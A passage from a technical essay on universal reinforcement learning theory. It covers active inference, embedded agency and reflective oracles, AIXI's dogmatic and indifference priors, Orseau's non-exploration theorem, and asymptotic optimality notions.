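It also makes planning much harder. Klenske and Hennig note that the enlarged problem is nonlinear even when the original system is linear. The plan also depends on how well the agent learns. Suppose the agent needed two tries before it could update its estimate of the new option. With three steps left, any plan that started with the new option would be worth at most 1.6, so the agent should stay with the known one. An engineer who replaced the learning rule would have to recompute the plan, even if the world and the rewards stayed the same.

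### One quantity for information and preference

In dual control, information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions later. Active inference, which developed from the neuroscientist Karl Friston's work on the brain, makes information valuable in itself and has no separate reward. It represents an agent's preferences as a probability distribution over observations, in which preferred observations are more probable. For instance, an agent meant to stay warm gives warm readings a high probability.

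Corva (2026), in *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference*, sets out the formula. For each policy $\pi$, the agent has a prediction $q(x\mid\pi)$ of the hidden state $x$ and a prediction $q(o\mid\pi)$ of the observation $o$. Its preferences are a distribution $\tilde p(o)$. It chooses the policy with the lowest expected free energy:

$$G(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbf{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(x\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,q(x\mid\pi)\big)\big]}_{\text{information}} \;-\; \underbrace{\mathbf{E}_{q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln\tilde p(o)\big]}_{\text{preference}}.$$

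$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Here it measures, in nats, how much an observation would change the agent's beliefs about the hidden state. The second term is high when the agent expects to observe what it prefers.

To compare this with expected reward, take any reward $r(o)$ and define $\tilde p(o)$ as $e^{r(o)}/Z$, where the constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Then $\ln\tilde p(o) = r(o) - \ln Z$, and so

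$$G(\pi) = -\,\text{expected information} - \text{expected reward} + \ln Z.$$

The constant doesn't affect the choice. The agent maximises expected reward plus expected information, with one nat worth the same as one unit of reward.

This changes its behaviour. Suppose the agent has one step left and must choose between the known option and the new one. By trying the new option, the agent would learn which kind of option it is, which is worth 0.67 nats. The new option's total is therefore 0.67 + 0.4 = 1.07, compared with 0.6 for the known option, so the agent tries it, even though it will never be able to use what it learns. AIXI would take the known option. If every reward were multiplied by 4, the totals would be 2.27 for the new option and 2.4 for the known one, and the active inference agent would also choose the known option. Rescaling the rewards like this never changes AIXI's choice.

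The two kinds of agent can agree when no action affects how much the agent learns. In the original ship problem, each gauge reading provides $\tfrac12\ln(1+3/6)$, about 0.20 nats, wherever the navigator steers. The information term is therefore the same for every policy and does not affect the comparison between them. Corva reports that Koudahl, Kouw and de Vries proved this for linear systems with Gaussian noise, provided that actions are simply added to the state.

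Corva shows that making the gauge less accurate away from the line is enough to bring curiosity back. If the predicted position has a variance of 2 and the gauge's error has a variance of $1+x^2$ at $x$ metres from the line, then a reading on the line provides about 0.55 nats of information and a reading 2 metres away provides about 0.17. These figures follow Corva in evaluating the error at the predicted position. The agent therefore has a reason to stay near the line that doesn't depend on its preferences.

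In a preprint, Corva argues that active inference has rediscovered an older result from control theory. In 1974, Yaakov Bar-Shalom and Edison Tse claimed that, for linear systems with a quadratic cost, certainty equivalence is optimal exactly when actions cannot change the uncertainty of later estimates. Milan Derpich and Serdar Yüksel later found an exception, in which actions do affect the uncertainty but certainty equivalence is still optimal. The other half of the claim still holds, so if actions cannot affect the uncertainty, the navigator can estimate and steer separately.

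One can argue that active inference removes the split between knowing and acting, because beliefs and preferences are both probabilities and a single quantity governs both learning and choice. But one can also argue that it only renames the split, because $\tilde p$ is still a separate factor. We could replace a preference for warmth with a preference for cold without changing $q$, which the agent uses for all its forecasts. If it used $\tilde p$ instead, its forecasts would be badly wrong.

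Renaming isn't the whole story, though, because no reward on observations can reproduce all of the agent's choices. The same quantity can be written as

$$G(\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,\tilde p(o)\big) + \mathbf{E}_{q(x\mid\pi)}\big[H[p(o\mid x)]\big],$$

where the last term is the average uncertainty about the observation even if the agent knew the state. Suppose $\tilde p$ gives a fast delivery and a safe delivery probability 1/2 each, and the robot can always see which one it has made. If it chooses either kind for certain, $G$ is $\ln 2$, about 0.69. If it takes an action that leads to each with probability 1/2, $G$ is 0. The agent prefers the gamble to both of its possible results, which no maximiser of expected reward can do. Active inference therefore changes what an agent pursues, but its predictor remains a distinct part that can serve other preferences.

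### Agents that belong to the world they model

AIXI has a more basic separation, between the agent and everything else. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) compare AIXI to someone playing a video game. The player watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game, so nothing in the game can change how the player thinks. A physical agent's computer obeys the same laws as its surroundings, so events in those surroundings can change how the agent thinks. Researchers call the problem of describing such an agent "embedded agency."

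The separation comes from AIXI's universal mixture, whose programs take the agent's actions as given. Such a program can simulate a world in which a falling rock crushes the agent's computer, so that later actions have no effect. But AIXI's planner still assumes it will choose the best action at every later step, so it cannot account for an event that changes how it chooses.

The simplest alternative is to treat the whole history, actions included, as a single sequence and apply Solomonoff induction to it. Each hypothesis is now a universe $\lambda$ that generates the actions as well as the percepts, and the agent's own actions become evidence about which universe it is in. If $\rho$ is the weighted average of all universes, taking action $a$ after history $h$ changes the weight of $\lambda$ to

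$$w_\lambda(ha) = w_\lambda(h)\,\frac{\lambda(a\mid h)}{\rho(a\mid h)}.$$

In AIXI's mixture, actions never change the weights on their own.

The prisoner's dilemma shows the difference this makes. Two players each cooperate or defect. Both get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the agent thinks the other player may have a similar design, and considers two universes equally likely. Each player cooperates with probability 0.9 in one universe and 0.1 in the other. Within each universe, the players choose independently.

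If the agent cooperates, the weight of the first universe rises to 0.9, so the probability that the other player cooperates is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If the agent defects, that probability is 0.18. An agent that treated its action as an outside input would use 0.5 in both cases.

| Treatment of the agent's action | Expected reward for cooperating | Expected reward for defecting |
|---|---|---|
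| Outside input | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Evidence about the universe | 1.64 | 1.36 |

Philosophers call the first way of reasoning causal decision theory and the second evidential decision theory. A causal decision theorist would object that cooperating doesn't make the other player cooperate. Both theories use a prediction to choose an action, but they disagree about which prediction is relevant.

Wyeth and Hutter define joint AIXI as the agent that plans with the joint universal distribution, and prove that this distribution can fail in a very simple environment. The agent chooses 0 or 1 and its reward is the number it chose. AIXI's mixture gives this environment some fixed weight, so the probability of the correct rewards, given the actions, never falls below that weight. With the joint distribution, this probability falls towards zero for some infinite sequences of actions, so the predictor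 never fully learns that the reward equals the action.

Those action sequences are uncomputable, so no computable universe can generate a history that contains them. This is a problem for the joint distribution, which has to predict actions as well as percepts, but not for AIXI's mixture, which only has to predict percepts.

The failure arises because Solomonoff's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than one. Wyeth and Hutter prove that if we rescale them to add up to one, the joint distribution eventually predicts the percepts of any deterministic environment, whatever the actions. In the copying environment, the original predictor therefore keeps giving too much probability to there being no next symbol, but it doesn't come to favour the wrong reward. It is not known whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

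Their proofs also assume that an adversary picks the actions, but joint AIXI picks its own, and nobody knows whether it would ever produce one of the bad sequences. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that the difficulty of proving anything about joint AIXI justifies Hutter's original decision to give actions a separate role.

### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Joint AIXI has no guarantee of learning because its own behaviour lies outside its hypotheses. AIXI's actions are harder to compute than any environment in its class, and the usual convergence theorems require a grain of truth, meaning the process that generates the data must have some weight in the mixture.

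Ordinary AIXI faces the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI. Adding the other agent's policy to the class doesn't solve it, because the larger class changes the first agent's predictions and may change its policy. The second agent then has to add this new policy to its own class, which may change its behaviour in turn, and so on. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of environments that already contains the agents who reason about it. For repeated games, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that agents with a grain of truth eventually play an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain much by changing only their own strategy.

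A solution came from reflective oracles, which Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015. An oracle is an imaginary device that a program can consult for answers it cannot compute. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can consult the same oracle, such as whether a given program outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2.

The oracle can avoid paradox by answering at random when the true probability is exactly 1/2. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether its own probability of outputting 1 is above 1/2, then outputs 0 after a "yes" and 1 after a "no". If the probability were above 1/2, the oracle would say "yes" and the program would always output 0, which is a contradiction. If it were below 1/2, the oracle would say "no" and the program would always output 1, which is also a contradiction. The probability must therefore be exactly 1/2,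 and the oracle can make it so by saying "yes" half the time.

Fallenstein and colleagues proved that consistent oracles exist for all such programs together. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein showed that one such oracle is limit-computable, and that environments built with it can contain AIXI-like agents that reason about the same class of environments. Wyeth and Hutter consider this an excellent and perhaps underrated approach to embedded agency, but a seriously limited one because the agents still have unlimited computing power.

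*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, by Alexander Meulemans and colleagues, extends this solution to agents that include themselves in the universe they predict. Their mixture $\rho$ contains a self-model, $\rho(a\mid h)$, that predicts the agent's next action, and an environment model, $\rho(e\mid ha)$, that predicts the next percept. If $\rho$ has a grain of truth, both models' predictions converge to the truth along the agent's actual history.

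Some of these agents compare actions by looking a few steps ahead and assuming that they will then behave as the self-model predicts. These predictions may be poor at first, but the history includes the actions the agent chose by planning, so the self-model gradually learns to predict them. A two-step planner that predicts its own two-step planning in effect looks four steps ahead. When the self-model learns to predict this as well, the agent looks even further ahead. Under some extra assumptions, this planning converges to planning with an infinite horizon, as in Self-AIXI, an earlier agent that also predicts its own actions.

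In such an agent, the predictor does much of the planning. The planner also affects what the predictor has to learn, because a universe contains the agent, so changing the planner changes the universe. An ordinary environment is the same whichever planner the agent uses.

The paper also provides an alternative to reflective oracles, called a reflective universal inductor. This is a mixture of universes in which programs can query an oracle about the mixture's own predictions, such as whether the probability that the next bit is 1 exceeds some threshold. Meulemans and colleagues prove that such a mixture exists by limiting how many queries a program may make before each output. This limit rules out optimal planning over an infinite horizon.

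Some of the paper's results support separating learning from acting. One version of the agent searches over all policies for the best one and ignores its self-model. It plans with $\rho(e\mid ha)$, just as AIXI plans with $\xi$. If the agent's prior treats its policy and its environment as independent, the embedded agent behaves exactly like an ordinary agent with separate beliefs about each. Reflective oracles also work for ordinary agents, so two AIXI-like agents can predict each other while keeping prediction and planning separate.

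The division between learning and acting becomes harder to defend when the prior links the agent's policy to its environment. Meulemans and colleagues prove that the Solomonoff prior over universes always links them, because a universe in which several agents share a design takes fewer bits to describe than one in which each agent is different. We could still define an ordinary environment with the percept probabilities $\rho(e\mid ha)$, and a planner using it would choose the same actions. But an agent that believed in only that environment would have no uncertainty about which universe it was in, so it could behave differently from the original agent if both explored by acting on a randomly chosen hypothesis.

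The agent can calculate $\rho(e\mid ha)$ only if it gives action $a$ a probability above zero, since otherwise the formula for updating the weights divides by zero. Meulemans and colleagues therefore require a "grain of uncertainty", which means that the mixture gives every action a probability above zero. An agent that was certain of its next action could not predict what would happen if it did something else, so its planner could not compare that action with the alternatives.

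## What an agent fails to learn about actions it never takes

AIXI's own mixture avoids this division by zero because it takes actions as given. It assigns a probability to every percept that might follow any action, including an action the agent is certain not to take. The planner can therefore always compare its options, but the comparison is only as good as those probabilities. The case for treating knowing and acting as separate parts assumes that a universal predictor will supply the probabilities the planner needs, which is true for actions the agent takes but can fail badly for actions it never takes.

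### What AIXI does learn

AIXI learns the value of what it is doing. Take any policy $\pi$, and let the true environment $\mu$ be any environment in the mixture. If the agent follows $\pi$, then

$$V^\pi_\xi(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0.$$

The left-hand term is the agent's estimate of its policy's value, and the other term is the true value. Hutter proved a version of this for the average over possible histories in his 2005 book (Theorem 5.36). *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) strengthened it to hold with probability 1 along the history that actually occurs.

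The proof starts from the fact that the mixture $\xi$ assigns every history at least $w_\mu$ times the probability that $\mu$ assigns it. By a theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins published in 1962, the largest difference between the probabilities that $\xi$ and $\mu$ assign to any event in the entire future must then shrink to zero. If we scale values to lie between 0 and 1, two estimates of a policy's value cannot differ by more than this largest difference. So once the probabilities under $\xi$ and $\mu$ are within 0.01 of each other for everything that might happen under $\pi$, the two estimates of $\pi$'s value are also within 0.01 of each other.

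Leike proves the same convergence for an agent that trusts only one hypothesis at a time, whichever gives the shortest combined description of itself and the data. He also proves a weaker form for a version of the Speed Prior.

However, the same policy $\pi$ appears in both terms. Suppose the left lever pays 0.2 at every step and the right lever pays 1. An agent that always pulls left will come to value its policy at 0.2, which is correct. The theorem allows it to believe anything at all about the right lever. Bayes' rule shows why. For two environments $\nu$ and $\rho$,

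$$\frac{w_\nu(h)}{w_\rho(h)} = \frac{w_\nu}{w_\rho}\cdot\frac{\nu(h)}{\rho(h)}.$$

If two hypotheses differ only about the right lever, they give the same probability to every history of left pulls. Their likelihood ratio is therefore always 1, and even after a million left pulls, the agent's relative confidence in them is the same as at the start.

A passive predictor can't get into this position. If two hypotheses disagree about the next symbol, that symbol arrives whatever the predictor believes, and it is evidence for one hypothesis over the other. If they never disagree about any symbol in the sequence, it makes no difference to the predictions which one is true. This is why the guarantees for Solomonoff induction are so strong. Leike and Hutter (2017) recall in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that if a forecaster who knows the true probabilities makes $E$ errors,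 Solomonoff's predictor makes at most $E + O(\sqrt{E})$. The planner, by contrast, needs probabilities for symbols that may never arrive because they would follow actions it may never take.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter (2015) used this gap to build a prior that can make AIXI stick to almost any behaviour. The construction starts with a computable policy $\pi$, such as always pulling left, and a small number $\varepsilon$, here 0.01.

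Define a punishing environment $\nu$ as follows. While the agent follows $\pi$, $\nu$ gives every percept the same probability as the ordinary universal mixture $\xi$. From the first departure onwards, it gives a reward of 0 forever. Leike and Hutter work with a class of environments broad enough to contain $\xi$ itself, and because $\pi$ is computable, the class contains $\nu$ as well. (In his thesis, Leike also covers classes that leave out $\xi$, by giving each environment its own punishing twin.)

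Now mix the two:

$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi = 0.5\,\nu + 0.005\,\xi.$$

Every environment with positive weight in $\xi$ also has positive weight in $\xi'$, so $\xi'$ is also a universal mixture. Its weights add up to 0.505, which is allowed because a universal prior may sum to less than 1.

Let the agent follow $\pi$ for any length of time, producing a history $h$. By Bayes' rule, its belief in the punishing environment is then

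$$w_\nu(h) = \frac{0.5\,\nu(h)}{0.5\,\nu(h) + 0.005\,\xi(h)} = \frac{0.5}{0.505} = \frac{1}{1.01} \approx 0.990.$$

The history cancels because $\nu(h) = \xi(h)$ whenever the agent has complied. The remaining weight, about 0.0099, stays with the ordinary mixture. Suppose the agent has by now learned that pulling left is worth 0.2. It compares its options like this:

| Next action | If $\nu$ is true (weight 0.990) | If $\xi$ is right (weight 0.0099) | Expected value |
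|---|---|---|---|
| Comply with $\pi$ | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Depart from $\pi$ | 0 | at most 1 | at most 0.0099 |

So it pulls left and faces the same weights at the next step. In truth the right lever pays 1.

Evidence the agent gathers while complying cannot lower the weight of $\nu$, because $\nu$ and $\xi$ make identical predictions about compliance. If the agent departed even once, any reward above 0 would refute $\nu$. Expectimax takes the value of this information into account. The 1 in the bottom row assumes that if the threat is empty, the agent gets the maximum reward at every step from then on. But the agent thinks it has less than a 1% chance of surviving to use the information.

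Leike and Hutter's Theorem 7 gives the general result. For any computable policy $\pi$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a universal mixture under which $\pi$'s action is the only optimal one after every history in which the agent has followed $\pi$, provided that $\xi$ values $\pi$ above $\varepsilon$. If that value falls below $\varepsilon$, the agent has little to lose and may deviate from $\pi$.

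Their sequence prediction example shows that an agent can know the right answer and still not give it. AIXI guesses bits and earns 1 for each correct guess, and $\pi$ is a policy that gets every third bit right. The value of $\pi$ is about 1/3, well above $\varepsilon$, so an agent with the corresponding dogmatic prior follows it and does worse than one that guesses at random. Its predictor still works well. If the sequence is deterministic, the agent learns to predict which of its guesses will earn nothing, which amounts to knowing the right answer because there are only two symbols. It doesn't give that answer because it expects that doing so would end all reward.

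The same prior can trap an agent on any slot machine that pays out occasionally. Leike and Hutter add that any Bayesian agent, not just AIXI, is vulnerable in a world that reacts to its actions if we can reweight its prior freely.

### How little the reference machine has to change

A dogmatic prior corresponds to a slightly different reference machine, on which ordinary programs start with a short code that selects ordinary behaviour. Random input matches a seven-bit code with probability 1/128, which is close to $\varepsilon = 0.01$, so at that $\varepsilon$ ordinary programs become about seven bits longer. With $\varepsilon$ at one in a million, they would become 20 bits longer.

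A change of this size hardly matters for Solomonoff induction. By the invariance theorem, switching machines changes complexities by at most a constant, so it adds at most a constant to the bound on the predictor's total error.

A similar theorem for AIXI would limit how much reward an agent could lose when the machine changes. In the lever example, the agent loses 0.8 at every step, so its total loss grows for as long as it runs, even though the machine has changed by only seven bits. Leike and Hutter conclude that no invariance theorem for AIXI can exist without further assumptions about the machine.

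Under the indifference prior, AIXI has no preference between any two actions. Suppose the agent has two actions and a fixed lifetime of $m$ steps. The prior is defined by a universal machine on which every program starts with $m$ extra bits, one for each step, and the machine swaps the agent's two actions at every step whose bit is 1. These bits are random under the prior, so each action is equally likely to reach the environment unchanged or swapped for the other. The agent can't learn to predict the swaps, because each bit affects only one step and the earlier bits carry no information about the next. All policies therefore have the same value, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

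This prior is much more contrived than the dogmatic one. A lifetime of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 extra bits instead of seven, and the result no longer holds if we lengthen the agent's life and keep the same machine. Prediction is also vulnerable to such machines. If the shortest program has more than $m$ bits, the usual bound doesn't guarantee that Solomonoff's predictor will make fewer than $m$ errors.

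### Why AIXI stops exploring under any prior

Dogmatic priors are bad by design, but Hutter once conjectured roughly that AIXI would do well with any reasonable prior. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two senses of doing well. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if its shortfall $V^*_\mu - V^\pi_\mu$ goes to zero in every environment of the class, where $V^*_\mu$ is the best possible value from the agent's current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average shortfall over time goes to zero. A weakly optimal agent may keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of time spent on them goes to zero.

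Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly optimal in all computable environments. Orseau (2010), in *Optimality Issues of Universal Greedy Agents with Static Priors*, refuted this with a proof that covers any fixed prior. Lattimore and Hutter found this somewhat surprising, because people normally assume that Bayesian agents explore in a principled way. They also proved that, with a computable discount function, no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments, so AIXI can't be faulted for failing to meet that standard. But weak optimality is attainable in deterministic computable environments for some discount functions, including geometric discounting (a constant factor below 1 for each step of delay), and AIXI still doesn't achieve it.

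An example adapted from *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows how a sensible Bayesian comes to stop exploring. The left lever always pays 1/2. The right lever pays nothing before some unknown step $i$ and 1 from then on, or it never pays at all. The agent gives "never" a probability of 1/2 and each starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \ldots$ a probability of

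$$\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}.$$

With a discount factor of 0.9, an extra 1/2 at every step from now on is worth 5. Compared with never trying the right lever, an agent that tries it at step 0 gains 5 with probability 1/4 and loses 1/2 with probability 3/4. The expected gain is 7/8, so the agent should explore.

Suppose it tries the right lever again at step 100 and gets nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100. The later ones have a combined prior probability of 1/204, so the probability that the lever will ever pay is now

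$$\frac{1/204}{1/2 + 1/204} = \frac{1}{103}.$$

Further exploration could gain at most 5/103, about 0.05, on average, and the next attempt would almost certainly forfeit a reward of 1/2. Waiting doesn't change this, because the agent gets no evidence about the right lever while it pulls the left one, so it will never try the right lever again. If it made no attempt at step 100 or later, it stopped even sooner. If the right lever starts giving reward at step 101, the agent will receive half of the available reward for the rest of its life.

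Orseau's theorem generalizes this. Leike gives a short proof and credits the theorem in this form to Orseau (2013), *Asymptotic non-learnability of universal agents with computable horizon functions*. Consider an environment $\mu$ in which the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Pulling the right lever at step $t$ starts a run of zero rewards, which lasts until only a fraction $1/t$ of the agent's discounted future remains. With a discount factor of 0.95, a pull at step 400 is followed by 117 steps without reward.

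Suppose AIXI, acting in $\mu$, pulled right infinitely often. Each time it did, the true value of its policy would be at most $1/t$. By on-policy convergence, AIXI's own estimate of this value would also have to approach zero at these times.

But the estimate can't fall that far. AIXI could always pull left for ever, which is worth 1/2 in $\mu$. Since $\mu$ is deterministic and fits everything that has happened, its weight never drops below its prior weight $w_\mu$. AIXI must therefore value its best option at $w_\mu/2$ or more. If $w_\mu$ is 0.01, this minimum is 0.005. After step 400, the true value of exploring is less than 0.0025. Once AIXI's estimates are accurate to within 0.0025, it would value the policy it is following at less than 0.005, which is a contradiction. AIXI therefore pulls right only a finite number of times.

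Let $t_0$ be a step after AIXI's last exploratory pull. Define a second environment that matches $\mu$ until $t_0$, after which the right lever always gives reward 1. This environment is computable because its program can contain the number $t_0$ and doesn't need to compute AIXI. AIXI has the same history in both environments, so it acts identically. From then on, it receives 1/2 at every step when it could have received 1, so even its average shortfall doesn't vanish.

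Orseau calls this the "good enough effect", in which the agent eventually decides that its current strategy is good enough. The proof depends on the predictor's success. Because AIXI's estimates of its own policy become accurate, it can no longer overrate exploration, so it stops exploring.

Whether this counts as a defect depends on what we expect of the agent. *From AGI to ASI* presents it as natural behaviour, since AIXI explores only when it expects the results to be useful, unlike agents that receive a bonus for anything novel. Given its prior, AIXI is right to stop testing the lever, because testing it for ever would lose more expected reward in the worlds where nothing changes than it would gain in the others. I find no mistake in the planning, but the planner's beliefs about the actions it has given up may never become accurate.

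### When Bayes-optimal action is enough

Both failures disappear under some conditions, such as when an agent that cares only about its next reward predicts a deterministic sequence. Leike and Hutter remark that no threat of hell can deter an agent this "hedonistic". In the example of the policy that gets every third bit right, a far-sighted agent complies because $\pi$ is worth 1/3 in the long run. An agent with a one-step horizon considers only the current guess. Once it has learned that the prescribed guess is almost certainly wrong, complying is worth less than 0.0099, so it gives the other answer. It then earns a reward of 1, which refutes the punishing environment.

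The escape depends on the sequence being deterministic. Suppose each bit is 1 with probability 0.7 and $\pi$ always guesses 0. Complying is worth 0.3 at every step, while departing is worth about 0.0099 × 0.7, or 0.007, so even the short-sighted agent would keep guessing 0.

The other, more useful favourable case is an ergodic Markov decision process (MDP). In an MDP, the next percept depends only on the latest percept and action. Roughly speaking, an MDP is ergodic if the agent can always get back to any situation, so no mistake is permanent. If AIXI's hypotheses are limited to finite-state ergodic MDPs and its effective horizon grows without limit, it is strongly asymptotically optimal.

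This follows from the self-optimising theorem, which goes back to Hutter (2002). Let $\pi_1, \pi_2, \ldots$ be any sequence of policies. At step $t$, after history $h$, the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi^*_\xi$ satisfies

$$w_\mu(h)\left(V^*_\mu - V^{\pi^*_\xi}_\mu\right) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w_\nu(h)\left(V^*_\nu - V^{\pi_t}_\nu\right).$$

The right side is the weighted average shortfall of $\pi_t$ across all hypotheses. The Bayes-optimal policy has the smallest average shortfall of any policy, and its shortfall in the true environment is one term of that average. If the shortfall of $\pi_t$ goes to zero in every environment, so does the right side. Since the weight of the true environment stays above zero in the limit, the Bayes-optimal agent's shortfall in that environment must also go to zero.

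For ergodic MDPs, we can choose policies that ignore the past and explore everything from scratch. If this takes 1,000 steps, it uses a tenth of the time that matters to an agent looking 10,000 steps ahead, but only a thousandth for an agent looking a million steps ahead. As the horizon grows, this fraction becomes negligible. With a fixed horizon the fraction doesn't shrink, and Leike points out that a dogmatic prior can then trap the agent even in this class. Permanent punishment is impossible in an ergodic MDP, but a punishment that outlasts the agent's horizon deters it just as effectively.

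Leike says the theorem has caused great confusion because Hutter's 2005 statement was not explicit about where the history comes from. The policies $\pi_t$ have to do well after the history the agent has actually experienced. In the class of all computable environments, no sequence of policies can guarantee this, since some early mistakes are irreversible.

But a Bayesian agent can also take over the history of another policy, and if that policy explored enough, the agent can then act almost optimally. This result favors building the predictor and the planner separately. Given adequate data, the predictor draws the right conclusions and the planner uses them well, but neither ensures that the agent collects such data. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* therefore recommends adding a component for exploration.

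### Whether the bad priors are merely unnatural

A defender of AIXI can reply that nobody would choose a dogmatic prior. Leike and Hutter agree that the machines behind their two priors should count as unnatural. The reply is convincing for the indifference prior, because a machine with no programs shorter than the agent's lifetime is an odd choice.

This argument is less convincing for the dogmatic prior. When the policy is as simple as "always pull left", only an extremely strict limit on the code needed to translate between machines would exclude that prior.

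Training may not help either. A designer could show the agent that the threat is empty by forcing it to depart from $\pi$ once. But $\pi$ can be any computable policy, including "do what the trainer demands for a million steps, then always pull left". In that case the agent follows $\pi$ throughout training and still believes the threat at the end. In the online discussion *versions of aixi can be arbitrarily stupid*, one participant granted that there is a "fuzzy domain" of good universal priors, and another asked for a definition.

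Orseau's theorem holds for every fixed prior, so choosing a natural one would not avoid the problem. But the theorem only shows that AIXI fails in some environment, which the proof builds around the moment when AIXI stops exploring, and not how common such environments are. With a well-chosen prior, AIXI might stop exploring only after it had learned nearly everything worth knowing in most simple worlds.

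An invariance theorem for a restricted set of machines would settle the dispute in AIXI's favour. To avoid circularity, it would need a definition of a natural machine that doesn't mention how well AIXI performs on it. It would also need a proof that, on any such machine, AIXI loses only a limited amount of reward compared with an agent that knows the true environment. Orseau's theorem rules this out for the class of all computable environments, so the result would have to concern a smaller class, perhaps one in which every mistake is recoverable. Conversely, a proof that every reasonable definition of a natural machine admits some dogmatic prior would mean that no planner could rely on a universal predictor alone for its beliefs about untried actions.

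## Whether exploration can be added as a separate part

AIXI's planner stops testing alternatives once their expected reward is too low, so the predictor never receives the data that would correct it. An obvious fix is to leave both parts unchanged and add a third that decides when to explore. Researchers have designed several such agents since 2011 and proved that some eventually act as well as possible, in a sense that needs a careful definition.

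### What it means to act optimally in the end

Scale every value by the discount weight that remains, so that it always lies between 0 and 1. (Otherwise all values would shrink to zero over time, and any agent would look optimal.) The shortfall of a policy $\pi$ in environment $\mu$ at step $t$ is then

$$\Delta_t = V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}),$$

where $h_{<t}$ is the history that $\pi$ has itself produced. Strong asymptotic optimality requires $\Delta_t$ to go to zero with probability 1 in every environment of the class, and weak asymptotic optimality requires the same only of its average:

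$$\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n \Delta_t \to 0 \quad\text{with probability 1.}$$

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) adds optimality in mean, which requires the expected shortfall $\mathbf{E}[\Delta_t]$ to go to zero. An agent that pulls the wrong lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is weakly optimal, because the fraction of steps on which it makes a mistake goes to zero. It is not strongly optimal, because it never stops making mistakes. It isn't optimal in mean either, because the mistakes come at fixed steps, so the expected shortfall doesn't go to zero. In general, neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

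### Three impossibility results

Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly optimal in all computable environments. The two levers, with a discount factor of 0.95, illustrate why. Suppose the left lever pays 1/2 and the right lever pays nothing. Six right pulls in a row would reduce an agent's value from 0.5 to at most $0.5 \times 0.95^6$, about 0.37. A strongly optimal agent therefore never does this again after some step $T$.

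Consider a second environment that is identical to the first until $T$. From then on, the sixth consecutive right pull unlocks a reward of 1 for that pull and every later right pull. An agent that always pulls right has a value of at least $0.95^5$, about 0.77. The agent in question never pulls right six times in a row, so it sees exactly what it saw in the first environment. It earns at most 1/2 per step, and its shortfall stays above 0.27 permanently.

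An agent that acts at random can escape this argument, because it risks only a little at each step, while the deterministic agent had to commit to all six pulls. Suppose it pulls right at step $t$ with probability $t^{-1/6}$. Six right pulls in a row then have a probability of about $1/t$, and because the sum of $1/t$ is infinite, such runs never stop happening. But the probability of pulling right is only 1/10 by step one million and keeps falling, so the expected loss goes to zero.

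This resolves an apparent contradiction in the literature. Leike and Hutter's 2015 table of optimality notions lists strong optimality as impossible, but the theorem behind that entry is about deterministic policies. In 2016, Leike and colleagues described the question as open for stochastic policies. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) showed that a stochastic policy can be strongly optimal, using an agent that randomizes in much this way.

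Lattimore and Hutter's second result is that no computable deterministic policy is even weakly optimal. If an agent is computable, an environment's program can simulate it and give a reward of 1 only for the lever that the agent does not pull. The agent receives nothing, although a better-informed one could receive 1 at every step. Cohen and colleagues note that a small change extends the impossibility of strong optimality to computable agents that choose actions randomly. For instance, the environment could reward only the lever that the agent is less likely to pull, so the agent would get at most about half of the available reward. Lattimore and Hutter don't think this is a disaster for artificial intelligence, because the environment that defeats an agent is about as complex as the agent itself, and they doubt that the world is usually so hostile. It might be if the environment contained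 another learner, since each could then keep growing more complex to outwit the other.

The third result depends on how far ahead the agent looks. With discount weights of $1/(k(k+1))$, half of the weight that remains at step $t$ lies beyond step $2t$, so the agent looks ahead about as far as it has already lived. Hutter found this kind of discounting appealing, but Lattimore and Hutter proved that no deterministic policy is weakly optimal with it, whether computable or not. Suppose going left gives a reward of 1/2 and going right gives 1/4, except that right may start to give 1 after an agent has chosen it at every step from some step $t$ to step $2t$. If an agent kept repeating this experiment, its average value would repeatedly fall at least 1/64 below the best possible, because any experiment long enough to matter takes up a fixed share of its life. An agent that stopped experimenting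 would lose at least 1/8 in a world where right would have started to give 1.

Lattimore and Hutter's weakly optimal agent relies on the fixed horizon that geometric discounting provides. It goes through a list of environments and plans with the first one that fits its history. At step $t$, with probability $1/t$, it starts a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. If its model undervalues some plan, the agent will eventually carry out that plan by chance during a burst and find that the model is wrong. With natural logarithms, exploration takes up on average only about 95 of the agent's first million steps.

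An asymptotic guarantee can be very weak in practice. A particular sequence of 20 pulls occurs in roughly one burst in a million. The expected number of bursts by step $n$ is only about $\ln n$, so a million bursts would take about $e^{1{,}000{,}000}$ steps.

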